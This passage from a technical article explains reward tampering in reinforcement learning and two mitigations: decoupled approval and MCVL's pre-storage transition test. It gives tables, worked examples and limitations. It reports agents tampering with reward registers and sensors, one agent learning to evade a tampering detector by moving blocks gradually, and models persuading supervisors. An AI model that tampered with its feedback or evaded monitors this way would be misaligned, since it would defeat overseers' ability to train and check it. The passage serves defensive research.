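With these numbers and a small learning rate, the agent prefers tampering about 99% of the time, even though an honest query has the higher expected rating at every step. The cause is confounding by the current policy, which influences both the action and the query, so over the whole run the agent tends to query tampering when it is also tampering.

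The correction breaks the cycle at step 3. After the switch to honest work, the few tampering queries get ratings near 0 and lower Q(tampering) a lot, so both estimates fall together. Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between the estimates converges to the difference in true approval, which is 1 here.

Each algorithm ran 100 times from random initial estimates. The corrected version favored honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning on ratings of the agent's own actions did so in none. The 15 successes reflect favorable starting estimates. If Q(tampering) starts low enough, the agent rarely tampers on a step where it also queries tampering, so it may never learn the inflated value.

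A log that combines data from several versions of a policy can cause the same confounding. Suppose half of the log comes from a copy that tampers and queries tampering 90% of the time, and half from a copy that does each 10% of the time. In each half, honest queries get ratings 1 higher than tampering queries, but in the combined log tampering queries average 8.2 and honest ones 2.8. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the query's probability under the copy that drew it restores the correct order, with averages of 5 for tampering queries and 6 for honest ones. As with stale rollouts, the probability in the denominator has to come from the policy that produced the sample.

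### Deep agents in Unlock Door

Uesato and colleagues then tested neural-network agents. The Q-learning agents were based on R2D2, a distributed agent that learns from replayed experience. The policy-gradient agents (PG in the table) used PPO with clipping at 0.2. Training ran for about 100 million environment steps with 80 actors, and the standard reward-trained agent trained for three times as many hours. The supervisor was a network trained beforehand with access to the true rewards. It rated actions by their value for the task and did not penalize tampering.

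| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement over the standard agent comes from approval itself, which gives the agent no reason to seek out registers for later use. The approval agents collected apples as intended but threw a register when their route passed close to one. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and the importance correction accounts for half of the reduction in the Q-learning agent, from 19% to 12%. These figures average two seeds. Rates differed by less than three percentage points between seeds, except for the standard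 agents, where they differed by about 20. The remaining gap between 12% and 6% may arise because the correction works less well with neural networks than with a table of separate estimates.

The proof for policy gradients does not cover PPO's clipping, which depends on the sign of the advantage. A large corruption can flip that sign, so clipping could discard some inflated ratings and keep others. The 6% tampering rate matches that of the agent with a secure channel, which suggests that clipping did little harm here.

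Before training, the tampering detector caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling made no visible difference in a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the supervisor had learned to penalize tampering. Ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes there. Across 1,000 randomly generated small worlds, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every world, while the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

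### Corruption that favors its own query

The assumption of equal shifts rules out what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating only for queries about the same action. For example, a model might persuade its supervisor that one kind of shortcut is good.

If tampering in the running example adds 10 only when the query is also tampering, the average rating of a tampering query is 10π, while honest work still gets 1. The gradient is

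π(1 − π)(10π − 1)

This is negative as long as the learner tampers less than 10% of the time, so decoupling still discourages a rare exploit but reinforces a common one. Uesato and colleagues likewise expect that some protection could remain when self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely.

Logged data can remove this protection. If the actions came from a behavior policy that tampers 20% of the time, the average rating of a tampering query is 2. A learner that weights only the queries then moves toward tampering, even if its own tampering rate is one in a thousand. To avoid this, it would also have to weight each action by π(a)/μ(a), which brings the average rating back to 0.01.

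### Replay without importance ratios

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from another policy's data without computing any ratio. DDQN (Double Deep Q-Network) stores transitions in a replay buffer, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It repeatedly draws transitions from this buffer and moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the learner itself currently prefers in the next state s′.

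No importance ratio is needed because Q(s, a) is the value of an action given that the agent takes it, however likely any policy was to choose it. This reasoning depends on one-step targets. When the target includes several logged rewards, the later ones depend on the behavior policy's choices, and according to *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), n-step Q-learning does not correct for the difference between that policy and the one being learned.

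TD3 applies a similar approach to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Its policy outputs one action per state, and training moves this action in the direction that raises the estimated value. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) explains that this update does not average over actions, so it needs no importance ratio either. The estimated values come from Q-learning, which avoids the ratio for the reason already given.

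A stored tampering transition therefore gets full weight, however unlikely tampering is under the current policy. Suppose a learner estimates the value of honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first replay of a tampering transition with reward 10 raises the tampering estimate to 1.0. The second raises it to 1.9, and the learner switches entirely to tampering. If one stored transition in a thousand is tampering and each batch contains 32, the switch takes about 60 updates. Before the switch, exact importance weighting would give the transition a weight of zero, because the learner's policy never tampers.

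### MCVL tests a transition before storing it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, add a test at the entrance to the replay buffer. Their method, MCVL, trains a reward model that predicts the reward for each state and action. When the observed reward is close to the prediction, the transition goes straight into the buffer. Otherwise, MCVL does the following:

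1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the reward model and value estimates that the learner had before the test.
4. It stores the transition only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

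The score of a run of n steps is the predicted reward along the way plus the estimated value of the last state and action:

Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n), summed over t from 0 to n − 1

In the running example, suppose the reward model predicts 1 for honest work and 0 for tampering. An observed reward of 10 triggers the test. The copy trained on the transition learns to tamper and scores 0, while the other copy scores 1, so MCVL rejects the transition. If the reward model had mistakenly predicted 2 for tampering, MCVL would have accepted the transition.

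Opryshko and colleagues prove that if both scores are within ε of the policies' true returns, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The threshold is 2ε because the two scores can err in opposite directions.

The first step needs more than one update, because comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The behavior changed only after the value estimates had begun to favor the exploit, and by then the scoring favored it too. MCVL therefore trains each copy for 5,000 updates in two of the gridworlds, 500 in Box Moving and 7,500 in Rocks and Diamonds. It heavily overweights the new transition in one temporary copy to find out what the real learner would learn from it. That copy gets the transition in every batch of 32, while ordinary replay from a full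 buffer of 10,000 would draw it only about 16 times in 5,000 updates.

### Seven environments and Reacher's hidden button

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL with DDQN on four gridworlds and with TD3 on three robot tasks simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Together, the environments include both kinds of unintended reward.

| Environment | Source of unintended reward | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell gives +5, but using it repeatedly moves a box the wrong way | Flawed reward, or tampering if the cell is part of the reward process |
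| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | Flawed reward |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Tampering with the reward's inputs |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Tampering |
| Reacher | A hidden button gives +50 | Tampering |
| Ant | Hard impacts at speed make a motion sensor fail | Tampering with the reward's inputs |
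| HalfCheetah | Running fast with a low front makes a speed sensor fail | Tampering with the reward's inputs |

In Reacher, a robot arm moves toward a target whose position changes in every episode. The arm presses the hidden button by keeping its tip in one small region for 15 consecutive steps of a 50-step episode. Random movement almost never does this. TD3 typically found the button when the target was inside that region, so the first tampering transition could occur while the arm was reaching for the target as intended. The region stays the same across episodes, so the learner can return there for the bonus when the target is elsewhere. MCVL filtered these transitions out.

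Over ten seeds per task, the ordinary learners exploited the unintended rewards, while MCVL's true performance in all seven tasks was comparable to that of a learner trained on the true reward. MCVL also accepted useful surprises, rejecting nothing and learning the best policy in a version of Box Moving where the +5 did not interfere with moving the box.

A simpler baseline did nearly as well. It stored every transition but replaced the observed rewards with predictions from a reward model frozen after the initial training. It matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Reacher. Its performance collapsed in Absent Supervisor, where the reward model was inaccurate but MCVL still worked. It also did worse in Tomato Watering, but that comparison was unfair because MCVL used a transition model unaffected by the bucket's illusion. Absent Supervisor is therefore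 the main evidence that testing each transition helps beyond having a reward model trained on clean data.

### Clean starting data and the cost of each test

MCVL needs initial data without exploits, because the reward model otherwise cannot distinguish tampering from progress. The gridworld learners first trained in versions without the exploit. For the robot tasks, data from random actions was enough. In Box Moving, MCVL without initial training did no better than ordinary DDQN, while 300 steps in the safe version prevented hacking in every seed.

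The protection can weaken when the environment differs from the one in the starting data. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors instead of one made detection less consistent, although the change was purely visual. The method also misses flawed behavior that the reward model has already learned to reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts instead of finishing the course.

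Discarding rejected transitions worked better than storing them with a large penalty. The penalties made the temporary copies less likely to learn the exploit, so later tests were less likely to reveal it. *Steering RL Training* found penalties slightly better than screening for language models, but it relied on a separate monitor for detection, not on a copy learning to tamper.

With the default gridworld settings, each test requires 10,000 extra updates and 1,200 steps of simulated behavior. Testing only surprising rewards kept total training time to 1.8 times that of TD3 in Reacher, 3.0 times in Ant and 4.2 times in HalfCheetah. In nearly all the experiments, MCVL used the environment's true dynamics to run the two policies. A learned model of the dynamics worked in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one.

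### Wrong weights and wrong rewards

Decoupled Q-learning divides by the query's probability to correct the wrong weights that uneven sampling would otherwise produce. This correction is enough to compare honest work with tampering accurately, without anyone having to recognize tampering, because corruption raises the ratings of both equally.

DDQN and TD3 don't use importance weights, and their one-step targets don't need them. In the running example, DDQN correctly learns that tampering earns an observed reward of 10, but that reward is wrong. Adding the exact ratio would exclude the tampering transition for as long as the learner never tampers, but it would also exclude a better honest action that the learner had found through exploration. MCVL can accept the honest action and reject the tampering because it evaluates what the learner would learn from each, using predictions based on clean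 data.

Decoupled approval and MCVL also each have trouble with some of the other's test cases. The switch in Rocks and Diamonds raises the reward for rocks but not for diamonds, so a query about pushing a rock would get a higher rating than other queries. The proof for decoupled approval would then not apply. In REALab, an agent acting randomly often bumps into the registers and corrupts the feedback for the rest of the episode. Random data, which was clean enough for MCVL in Reacher, would therefore already contain tampering, so a developer would need a version of REALab with protected registers to collect the starting data.
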